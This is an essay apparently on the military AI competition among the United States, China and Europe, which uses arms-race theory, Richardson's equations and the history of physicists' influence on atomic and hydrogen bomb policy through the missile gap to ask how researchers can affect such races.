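# The military AI race between the United States, China and Europe, and what researchers can do about it

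## What an arms race is, and what it means for researchers to influence one

The United States, China and a number of European states are building artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, for jobs ranging from sorting satellite images to steering drones. Politicians and company heads often describe this competition as a race, and many of them conclude from this that if their side holds back, a hostile state will have the technology first. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance worrying that an American pause for safety might leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China).

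This hostile-state argument predates military AI. Physicists made it in 1939 about a German atomic bomb. Its strength in any given case depends first on what the rival state was building. A separate question is what researchers changed in their own state's military policy, whether by refusing to work on a weapon, advising, protesting, or urging its development. Answering either question requires defining terms that people use loosely, starting with "arms race".

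### Races with and without a finishing line

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up weapons partly in response to one another. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) similarly describes an enduring rivalry between hostile powers that prompts them to compete in acquiring military capability. Some scholars also set a numerical threshold. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace required military spending on both sides to grow by more than 10 percent a year in real terms, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent.

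Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied Wallace's threshold to AI and concluded that no AI arms race existed. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for US defense research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the defense budget. Doubling that sum in a single year would have raised total defense spending by less than one percent, which supports his conclusion under Wallace's definition. But software is cheap compared with ships, so a rivalry in software could become intense without raising total spending enough to meet the threshold. The figures are also six years old. Whether an AI arms race exists under the looser definition remains open, and answering that requires evidence about why each side builds as well as how much it spends.

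An arms race differs from commercial competition because the buyers are states, and what one state buys can make another less safe. A company that falls behind its competitors loses sales, and its customers may well benefit from the competition. AI blurs the distinction because one company can sell the same model to a bank and an army. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and notes that most investment in AI is private and unrelated to weapons. An American and a Chinese laboratory competing to sell chatbots are not in an arms race, but their work becomes part of one when a government buys or steers it with the rival country's military in mind.

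An arms race also has no finishing line. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan likens the AI competition to the space race, but Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon. Rivals copy or counter new weapons, so the only way to win for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. Followers also learn what works from a leader's success, Arbel and Tokson add. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI released its first, o1. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades. The history of weapons also can't settle whether AI could itself be the finishing line, as people who expect it to outdo humans at nearly everything would argue. In their view, AI could give its first owner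 a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

### States that fear and states that want

A state can enter an arms race without wanting anything its rival has. In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safe makes another feel threatened, and both arm. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the navies of Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. The British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told his king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British seldom considered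 how their own navy looked to Germany.

Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three outcomes: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It favored the railway because building looked better than letting Russia build alone. It did not list the outcome in which neither country builds, which is easy to overlook when people reason that "if we don't, they will."

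Some states, however, arm because they want to take something. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) calls these states "greedy" to distinguish them from states that expand out of fear, though it allows that a greedy state may also want security. The practical advice reverses for greedy states, because restraint that might calm a frightened rival may look like weakness to an expansionist one and lead it to ask for more. The political science site Good Authority gives Neville Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 as the classic case. Jervis had given the same warning. British leaders who blamed the First World War on needless mutual fear were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances. The political scientist Randall Schweller argues that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. That seems too strong, because a greedy state can also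 be afraid, and its neighbors can still misread one another.

A state may buy a missile because it is frightened or because it is greedy, and the purchase looks the same from outside. Officials often respond by assuming the worst. Glaser considers this a mistake in logic, because a purchase that either kind of state would have made is not evidence of which kind made it. Officials have to look for evidence elsewhere, for instance in what the rival's program was designed to do or whether the rival will accept inspection.

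### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to write the process down as mathematics. For one side, country A, he proposed

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is A's level of arms, y is its rival B's level, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. The term −ax is the cost burden, which slows growth as A's stock rises. The constant g covers motives independent of B's arms, such as an old grievance or an ambition. Country B has a matching equation, dy/dt = lx − by + h.

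If B's burden is b and its reaction is l, the two countries settle at a steady level when the product of their burdens, ab, is greater than the product of their reactions, kl. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets this condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. The constants g and h affect how high the steady level is, but not whether the two sides reach it.

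An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose arms are measured in billions of dollars and time in years, with k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10. Then ab is 4 and kl is 1, so the pair is stable. Both countries settle at 10, where the yearly change in each side's arms is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. Their arms shrink if both start at 15 and grow if both start at 4. Now suppose fear triples each side's reaction, so that k = l = 3. Then kl is 9, which exceeds ab. Each side's arms grow by 20 a year when both are at 10 and by 30 a year when both are at 20, and the growth has no limit.

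The equation uses B's actual arms, but governments react to their estimates of each other's arms. Suppose that, at the stable numbers, A's intelligence service wrongly insists that B has 20. A builds up to 15, and B responds by building up from 10 to 12.5. Both sides now have more weapons because of the mistake, and A's analysts can cite B's growth as evidence that they were right.

Faria and Martynyuk also find that even a pair with ab > kl can become unstable if both governments act on old figures, including figures for their own forces. For the stable numbers above, their formula gives a maximum delay of about half a year. With a longer delay, arms levels rise and fall in growing swings. They conclude that past such a threshold peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That goes further than the equations do, because Richardson's model doesn't include a decision to use force. Smith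 notes that three countries can also be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone.

Richardson's equations do not fit real states very well. He took the exponential growth of the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for them. But arms industries and generals at home could produce the same curve without any reaction to a rival, and so could two countries that both fear a third. Smith reports only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan between 1962 and 1997 came closest, and the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas rejected the action-reaction model entirely and thought that national armaments policy follows its own imperatives. The equations are most useful for sorting explanations. If a state armed while its rival was building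 little, the cause lies in g or in a bad estimate of y.

### Four things that go by the name of AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. For example, the US Department of Defense (which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out people and objects in drone video. Such software can help an officer choose a target, but it does not fire weapons.

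An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples include a ship's defensive gun shooting at incoming missiles in automatic mode and a drone that finds and destroys a vehicle on its own. Arbel and Tokson report that both sides in the war in Ukraine deploy drones with that ability. A drone that a pilot flies over a video link is not autonomous in this sense, and in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described current drones as still largely remote-controlled. Governments have no agreed definition, so any count of autonomous weapons depends on the definition used.

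Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An imagined example is a single system that could run a company's accounts, design a circuit board and argue a lawsuit as well as good professionals do. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. A military AGI is an AGI that a state builds or takes over for war, cyber operations, weapons research or strategy. The imagined system would become one if a defense ministry seized it and used it to plan attacks on a rival's power grid. Experts disagree about what such a system would change. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

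People who make the hostile-state argument often confuse these terms. If a rival has drone swarms, it has military AI and perhaps autonomous weapons, but the swarms are not evidence that it is building a military AGI.

### How researchers act on a race

Richardson said his arms race equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Researchers who want to slow a race try to make governments stop and think, or to change what they stand to lose by racing or holding back. In the strict sense, researchers influence a race when a state changes a military decision and would not have done so, or not at that time, without them. They can do this through five channels.

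- Refusing work. An engineer turns down a weapons project, or a company's staff press it to drop a contract. In Richardson's terms this raises a, the burden of arming.
- Advising government. In 2017 the JASON group, scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that deep neural networks were immature in reliability and hard to validate, and called this a potential roadblock to military use.
- Campaigning in public. AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter in 2015 that warned of a global arms race if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.
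- Talking with scientists on the other side. They command no army either, but they can correct an inflated estimate of y and explain what their own government fears.
- Supplying verification methods. Verification is the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, such as seismometers that pick up underground nuclear tests. Jervis argued that inspection helps when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Even perfect inspection can't rule out a later change of intentions, but it gives warning.

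Any of these can backfire. Scharre writes that "AI arms race" became a catchphrase for both opponents and supporters of military AI. In 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, used similar words to warn against falling behind China. Scharre does not trace Roper's language to the 2015 letter, but people can clearly turn a warning against a race into an argument for speeding up.

Replaceability limits what refusal can achieve. It is the degree to which others will do the work that a researcher or company refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten engineers leave a targeting project and the contractor finds ten equally good ones within three months. The refusal delays the project by at most three months and adds some recruiting costs. If only thirty people in the country have the skill and twenty-five refuse, the project may stop. Replacements may also be less careful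 than the people who left, so refusal could make the weapon worse as well as delay it.

A popular reason for taking the job, that "someone else will do it," implies that the researcher adds nothing to national defense, because the program would do just as well without them. The hostile-state argument applies the same reasoning to whole countries. It too depends on a factual claim, in this case that the rival can build the weapon and would build it whatever we do, which is false if the rival is mostly reacting to us.

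### What would count as evidence

Evidence that researchers influenced an arms race starts with a decision, such as a canceled program, a budget cut, a new testing rule or a treaty text. Signatures, speeches and press coverage are evidence only of opinion. The researchers must have acted before the decision, and the record should show that officials were inclined to decide differently until then. Drafts that changed after the advice arrived are good evidence, and so are private memoranda that cite it. Testimony from officials who opposed the change is better evidence than the researchers' own memoirs. Other explanations need checking one by one, especially cost, technical failure, a change of government and a change in the rival country's behavior. It also matters whether the work stopped or moved to another contractor.

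It is hard to prove that the JASON report influenced the Pentagon. The timing fits, since the Pentagon's AI strategy called for systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure" a year after the report. But armed forces already had strong reasons to want reliable equipment, as Scharre notes, and a strategy document is only a statement of intent. To credit JASON, a historian would need to see the drafts, and then find a program that the Pentagon delayed or tested harder as a result. Most such papers on decisions of the last ten years are still secret, so claims about recent influence will rest on weaker evidence than claims about the 1950s.

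The same test applies to researchers who want weapons. Some of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb later pressed for the hydrogen bomb. Smith distinguishes two traditions in the mathematics of war, a Lanchester tradition that uses mathematics to win wars and a Richardson tradition that uses it to stop them. The engineer Frederick Lanchester was modeling battles with a pair of differential equations at about the time Richardson began his own work. Influence in favor of a weapon may also be easier to prove, because building a bomb leaves evidence such as a budget line and a test site, while a weapon that nobody built leaves at most a few memoranda.

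## 1939–1945: the atomic bomb and the German programme

Researchers first urged their government to build the atomic bomb and later tried to limit its use. They began with the hostile-state argument. Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium, a process physicists named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, heard the news in New York in January 1939. Since 1933 he had been thinking about a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases particles that split others. He had already warned the British government that such a reaction might produce explosions thousands of times more powerful than those of ordinary bombs.

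Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia University. Fermi thought that fission would probably release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, and he answered Szilard's suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down a remote possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard's rule makes good sense when the possible loss is enormous and the precaution is easy to take, as it was in early 1939, when it meant holding back a few journal articles. By 1942 the precaution had become building the bomb first.

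### The pact that failed in Paris

A chain reaction keeps going only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Two groups, one at Columbia and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie, were trying to find out how many neutrons each fission releases. On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that the answer might lead to bombs, especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about fission research but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

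The Columbia group reached the same result by mid-March and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia on March 15. Four days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers, and on March 31 their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised support.

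Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish. He believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. Publishing first would also make it easier to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of Columbia backed. They expected copies to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American press release, which credited their own discovery to the Washington group, suggested that the secret was already out. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them.

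The French reasoned that others would publish if they did not. But Columbia was holding its papers back and released them only after Joliot-Curie refused. On April 22 the journal *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The article prompted George Thomson to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The failure of the pact therefore helped start the German research that Szilard feared. Secrecy would probably only have delayed that research, because, as Badash (1986) found, the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939.

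### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard then turned to the US government, with Albert Einstein's help. On August 2, Einstein (1939) signed a letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that a single uranium bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. The letter also warned that the United States had little good uranium ore, proposed that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, and hinted at a need for funds (Library of Congress, 2020).

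The letter reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. These facts suggested that Germany was interested in uranium, but they did not show that it was building a bomb. A government planning a reactor, or keeping its options open, could also have stopped exports.

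Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, delivered the letter on October 11, after war had broken out in Europe. Roosevelt's government set up a committee under Lyman Briggs to support and coordinate fission research. According to Weart, the committee did almost nothing. When Szilard raised the question of secrecy at one of its rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

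The larger American effort owed more to work in Britain than to the 1939 letter. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two more refugees, calculated that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions readily, to make a bomb. A British committee concluded in 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt approved an expanded American programme that October. Production plans followed in mid-1942. The letter led to an American committee, but it is hard to show that the bomb would have come later without the letter. There is a much stronger case for crediting refugee physicists as a group, because they supplied the warning in both countries and the key calculation in Britain.

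### Censorship, and a reader who noticed it

American physicists organized secrecy themselves in 1940. Szilard began by withholding his own paper on reactor design. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded Fermi to keep it secret.

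In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a National Research Council committee to set up a wider system. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his group circulated them by mail and withheld the sensitive ones. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates so that authors would not lose credit, much as Weisskopf's plan had offered. But now France was collapsing, and Breit sat on an official committee. Within weeks his group controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

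Withholding Fermi's figure for carbon probably hurt the German programme. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, because even with a working reactor Germany would still have been a long way from a bomb.

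But a careful reader could notice that the papers had stopped. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that these countries were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Joseph Stalin to urge a Soviet program. On September 28, 1942, the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume, and in April 1943 it founded a special laboratory. The laboratory had about 100 staff in 1944, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025).

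Stalin may never have seen Flyorov's letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, although the dates suggest that Flyorov was influential. Soviet spies had also reported the British and American work in 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, and those reports could have led to the same decision without him. Either way, an American program aimed at Germany had given the Soviet Union a reason to start its own.

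### What Germany was building

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence reports to support this, but assumed that German scientists had understood the same physics and that their government had drawn the same conclusion. The argument also helped his case for speeding up his own program.

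Compton's physics was right, but his conclusion was wrong. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. They continued a fairly small program of reactor research but, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, never organized it into a large industrial one. Some of what alarmed the Allies was real. For example, HistoryNet mentions that Germany quickly rebuilt a damaged heavy water plant in Norway. Germany needed heavy water partly because of its mistake about carbon.

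By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wanted every report of German interest or raw material explained away before he would disregard the danger. Few intelligence services could meet that standard, because failing to find a program does not prove that none exists.

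Groves also sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the Allied armies. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, it captured papers at Strasbourg. The U.S. Army quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later wrote that the papers were "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research. In August 1945, ten German scientists held by the British at Farm Hall in England heard about Hiroshima and at first refused to believe it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces their conversation, in which Werner Heisenberg guessed that some dilettante had bluffed the Americans. Compton had assumed that the Germans would judge the bomb possible because he did, and Heisenberg made the opposite mistake about the Americans.

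### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and no other scientist is known to have left for that reason. Security officers accused him of spying in a file they had compiled. They dropped the accusation but forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade anyone else to do the same.

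In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat gives several reasons why others stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though this rests on Rotblat's memory about forty years later. But the project's leaders had considered Japan as a target well before Alsos reached Strasbourg. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, had discussed with Roosevelt in June 1943 how the program's emphasis would change if the target were Japan.

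In Richardson's terms, the American program began as a reaction to y, the rival's arms, but y turned out to be close to zero. By 1945 the program continued because of g, the motives that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as beating Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

### Advice on using the bomb

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton reported this to his Chicago laboratory, where seven scientists, including Szilard, formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. On June 11, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use in war.

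The Franck Report argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement was possible. If one was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. If not, revealing the bomb would start an arms race, which the United States would do better to delay while it extended its lead. The report admitted that this second argument also counted against a demonstration of the bomb. The argument also assumed that other countries were waiting for proof that the bomb worked, but the Soviet programme had already begun. The report was more accurate in predicting that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

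A Scientific Panel advising the Interim Committee (Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi) disagreed with the proposal. On June 16, 1945, they wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also said that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The Interim Committee agreed on June 21, but it had reached the same view three weeks earlier, so the panel did not change the decision.

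The panel had also recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and asking how they might cooperate. The Interim Committee followed the panel's advice in full where it already agreed. On this recommendation, it decided only that President Harry Truman should mention to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference that a new kind of weapon was coming, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI.

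Szilard next wrote a petition to Truman. The first version asked him not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The July 17 version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), opposed using the bomb unless Japan had refused surrender terms that the United States had made public in detail. It had 70 signatures, including his own. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

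### A reasonable fear and a wrong estimate

In 1939 it was reasonable to act on the fear of a German bomb, because Germans had discovered fission, Germany had excellent physicists, and nobody could rule out a Nazi monopoly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, Einstein later said that he would have "never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail. He could not have known that in 1939, when the Germans had not yet decided whether to pursue a bomb.

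The defense is weaker for the years after 1942. The United States committed itself to production that summer, but Groves did not appoint a dedicated group to investigate the German program until late 1943. The Americans knew so little partly because they started looking late, a mistake that anyone proposing a "Manhattan Project" for AGI could avoid. When evidence about the German program arrived, it had little effect on the American one.

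The physicists' advice persuaded the government to start the program, although this took three years and help from Britain. They knew something that officials did not, and they were offering a powerful weapon to governments that were at war or expected to be. In 1945 they were asking the same government to give up a military advantage, and officials could choose among scientists who disagreed. Secrecy, which Szilard had pressed for in 1939 and 1940, also kept him from taking his case to the public. The physicists had the most influence before the program existed, but the letter to Roosevelt did not say what should happen if Germany turned out not to be building a bomb.

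## 1945–1972: the hydrogen bomb, the missile gap and the first arms treaties

After Hiroshima the physicists could talk openly about the bomb, and by the end of November 1945 they had turned President Truman against a bill that the US Army had helped draft.

The May-Johnson bill reached Congress on October 3, 1945. It would have put atomic energy under a commission of civilians and officers, with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the wartime laboratories sent delegates to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The delegates argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that the secrecy rules would damage science, and that the weapons needed international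 control. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on December 20. It became law in August 1946 and created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run weapons work and peaceful uses.

This is a strong case of scientists influencing policy, because the administration wanted its own bill passed quickly, the scientists lobbied against it, and Congress passed a different one. But the scientists did not get everything they wanted. Late changes to the law added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets, and under Eisenhower the armed forces began to take custody of nearly all the bombs, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. The law also set no limit on how many bombs the AEC could make.

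### Who would disarm first

International control was harder, because it needed Soviet consent. Oppenheimer drafted most of the first detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Its premise was that inspectors alone could not stop a state from cheating. An international authority would therefore own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among countries so that no state would gain much by seizing those on its soil. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases once the authority existed.

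Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it tougher by demanding guaranteed punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. Andrei Gromyko responded with a Soviet plan five days after Baruch's presentation.

| | Baruch Plan, June 14, 1946 | Gromyko Plan, June 19, 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gives up | Bomb-making and its existing bombs, after controls and penalties are working | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect |
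| The Soviet Union gives up | Information about its uranium at the start, then its dangerous plants and its veto over punishment | The right to build a bomb |
| Who checks | An international authority that runs dangerous plants and inspects others | A committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes | The United Nations, with no veto | Each state under its own laws |

Each government wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States still had bombs, and the United States could withdraw early, having lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb. The dispute over the formal veto mattered less, because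 the only real sanction against a great power was war.

In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned his government that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. His warning had some effect on the Soviet negotiating position, and within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but the bomb program continued.

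Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail, and the evidence about Stalin supports them. He was reacting to an American monopoly on the bomb, but the arsenal was smaller than almost anyone knew. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they could use 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

### The hydrogen bomb

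The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, years earlier than Groves had predicted. Some American scientists wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super." This type of bomb uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes the explosion bigger.

The AEC asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of them met under Oppenheimer at the end of October, and none would endorse it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. The bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians. Smaller versions seemed to offer no savings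 over fission bombs. The same report urged the AEC to study ways of producing more bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the advisers were not asking for general restraint.

Six of the eight wanted an unconditional promise never to build the Super, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide." They answered the hostile-state argument by writing that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge against the weapon. They thought it could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. There was some evidence for this, since an American aircraft had collected debris from the Soviet atomic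 test within days.

Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, feared that the Soviet Union might build one first. In October 1949, Ernest Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington to lobby for the bomb and for reactors to make tritium, the hydrogen isotope needed to ignite it. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, believed that American security depended on "more, and more powerful, nuclear weapons," in the words of *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018). On November 25 he wrote to Truman that it was unwise to renounce a weapon an enemy was likely to have, and that moral objections would not deter a government of atheists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had the bomb.

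Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, he asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. In this account, he did not ask whether the Russians would build the bomb if the United States did not. His reasoning, like that of the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, left out the outcome in which neither side builds, which Fermi and Rabi had tried to make possible.

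Soviet physicists had already begun studying the hydrogen bomb. In June 1948, Igor Tamm formed a group in Moscow to help assess whether it was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The first Soviet design, Truba ("tube"), grew out of ideas that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. Andrei Sakharov, a student of Tamm's, saw little promise in it and proposed a layered design, Sloyka, named after a pastry. Only a few physicists were working on the problem, because the atomic bomb had priority. On February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its designers to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman's advisers were right about Soviet interest, but the American decision probably made the Soviet work more urgent.

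Sakharov later concluded that Stalin would not have matched American restraint. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb program, would have seen it as a trick or as stupidity and pressed ahead either way. Sakharov was 28 in 1949 and had no part in high policy, so this is an informed guess about the two men's characters. But it agrees with what Gromyko said about the atomic bomb, and it counts heavily against the majority's hope of setting an example.

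It counts for less against Fermi and Rabi, whose proposal could survive Soviet cheating. In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, examined what might have happened if the United States had waited. The first American hydrogen device, Mike, exploded on November 1, 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons (equal to 10 million tons of TNT). Two weeks later the United States tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the Sloyka that Sakharov's team exploded in August 1953. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the more powerful two-stage kind until November 1955. York concluded that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still have caught up in time, protected by its large stock of fission bombs. He was writing with hindsight, and Truman could not have known how far the Soviet designers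 had got. But Truman did not have a workable design either. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would fail, and he and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked only the following year.

In 1954 Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, convened a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer lost his access to secret work.

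### The missile gap

The next large estimate of a rival's weapons was far too high. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than they did. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the new Corona satellites, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. By that count, the forecast had been at least five times too high, and perhaps twenty. Later accounts usually put the true number at four, which would make the forecast 35 to 50 times too high.

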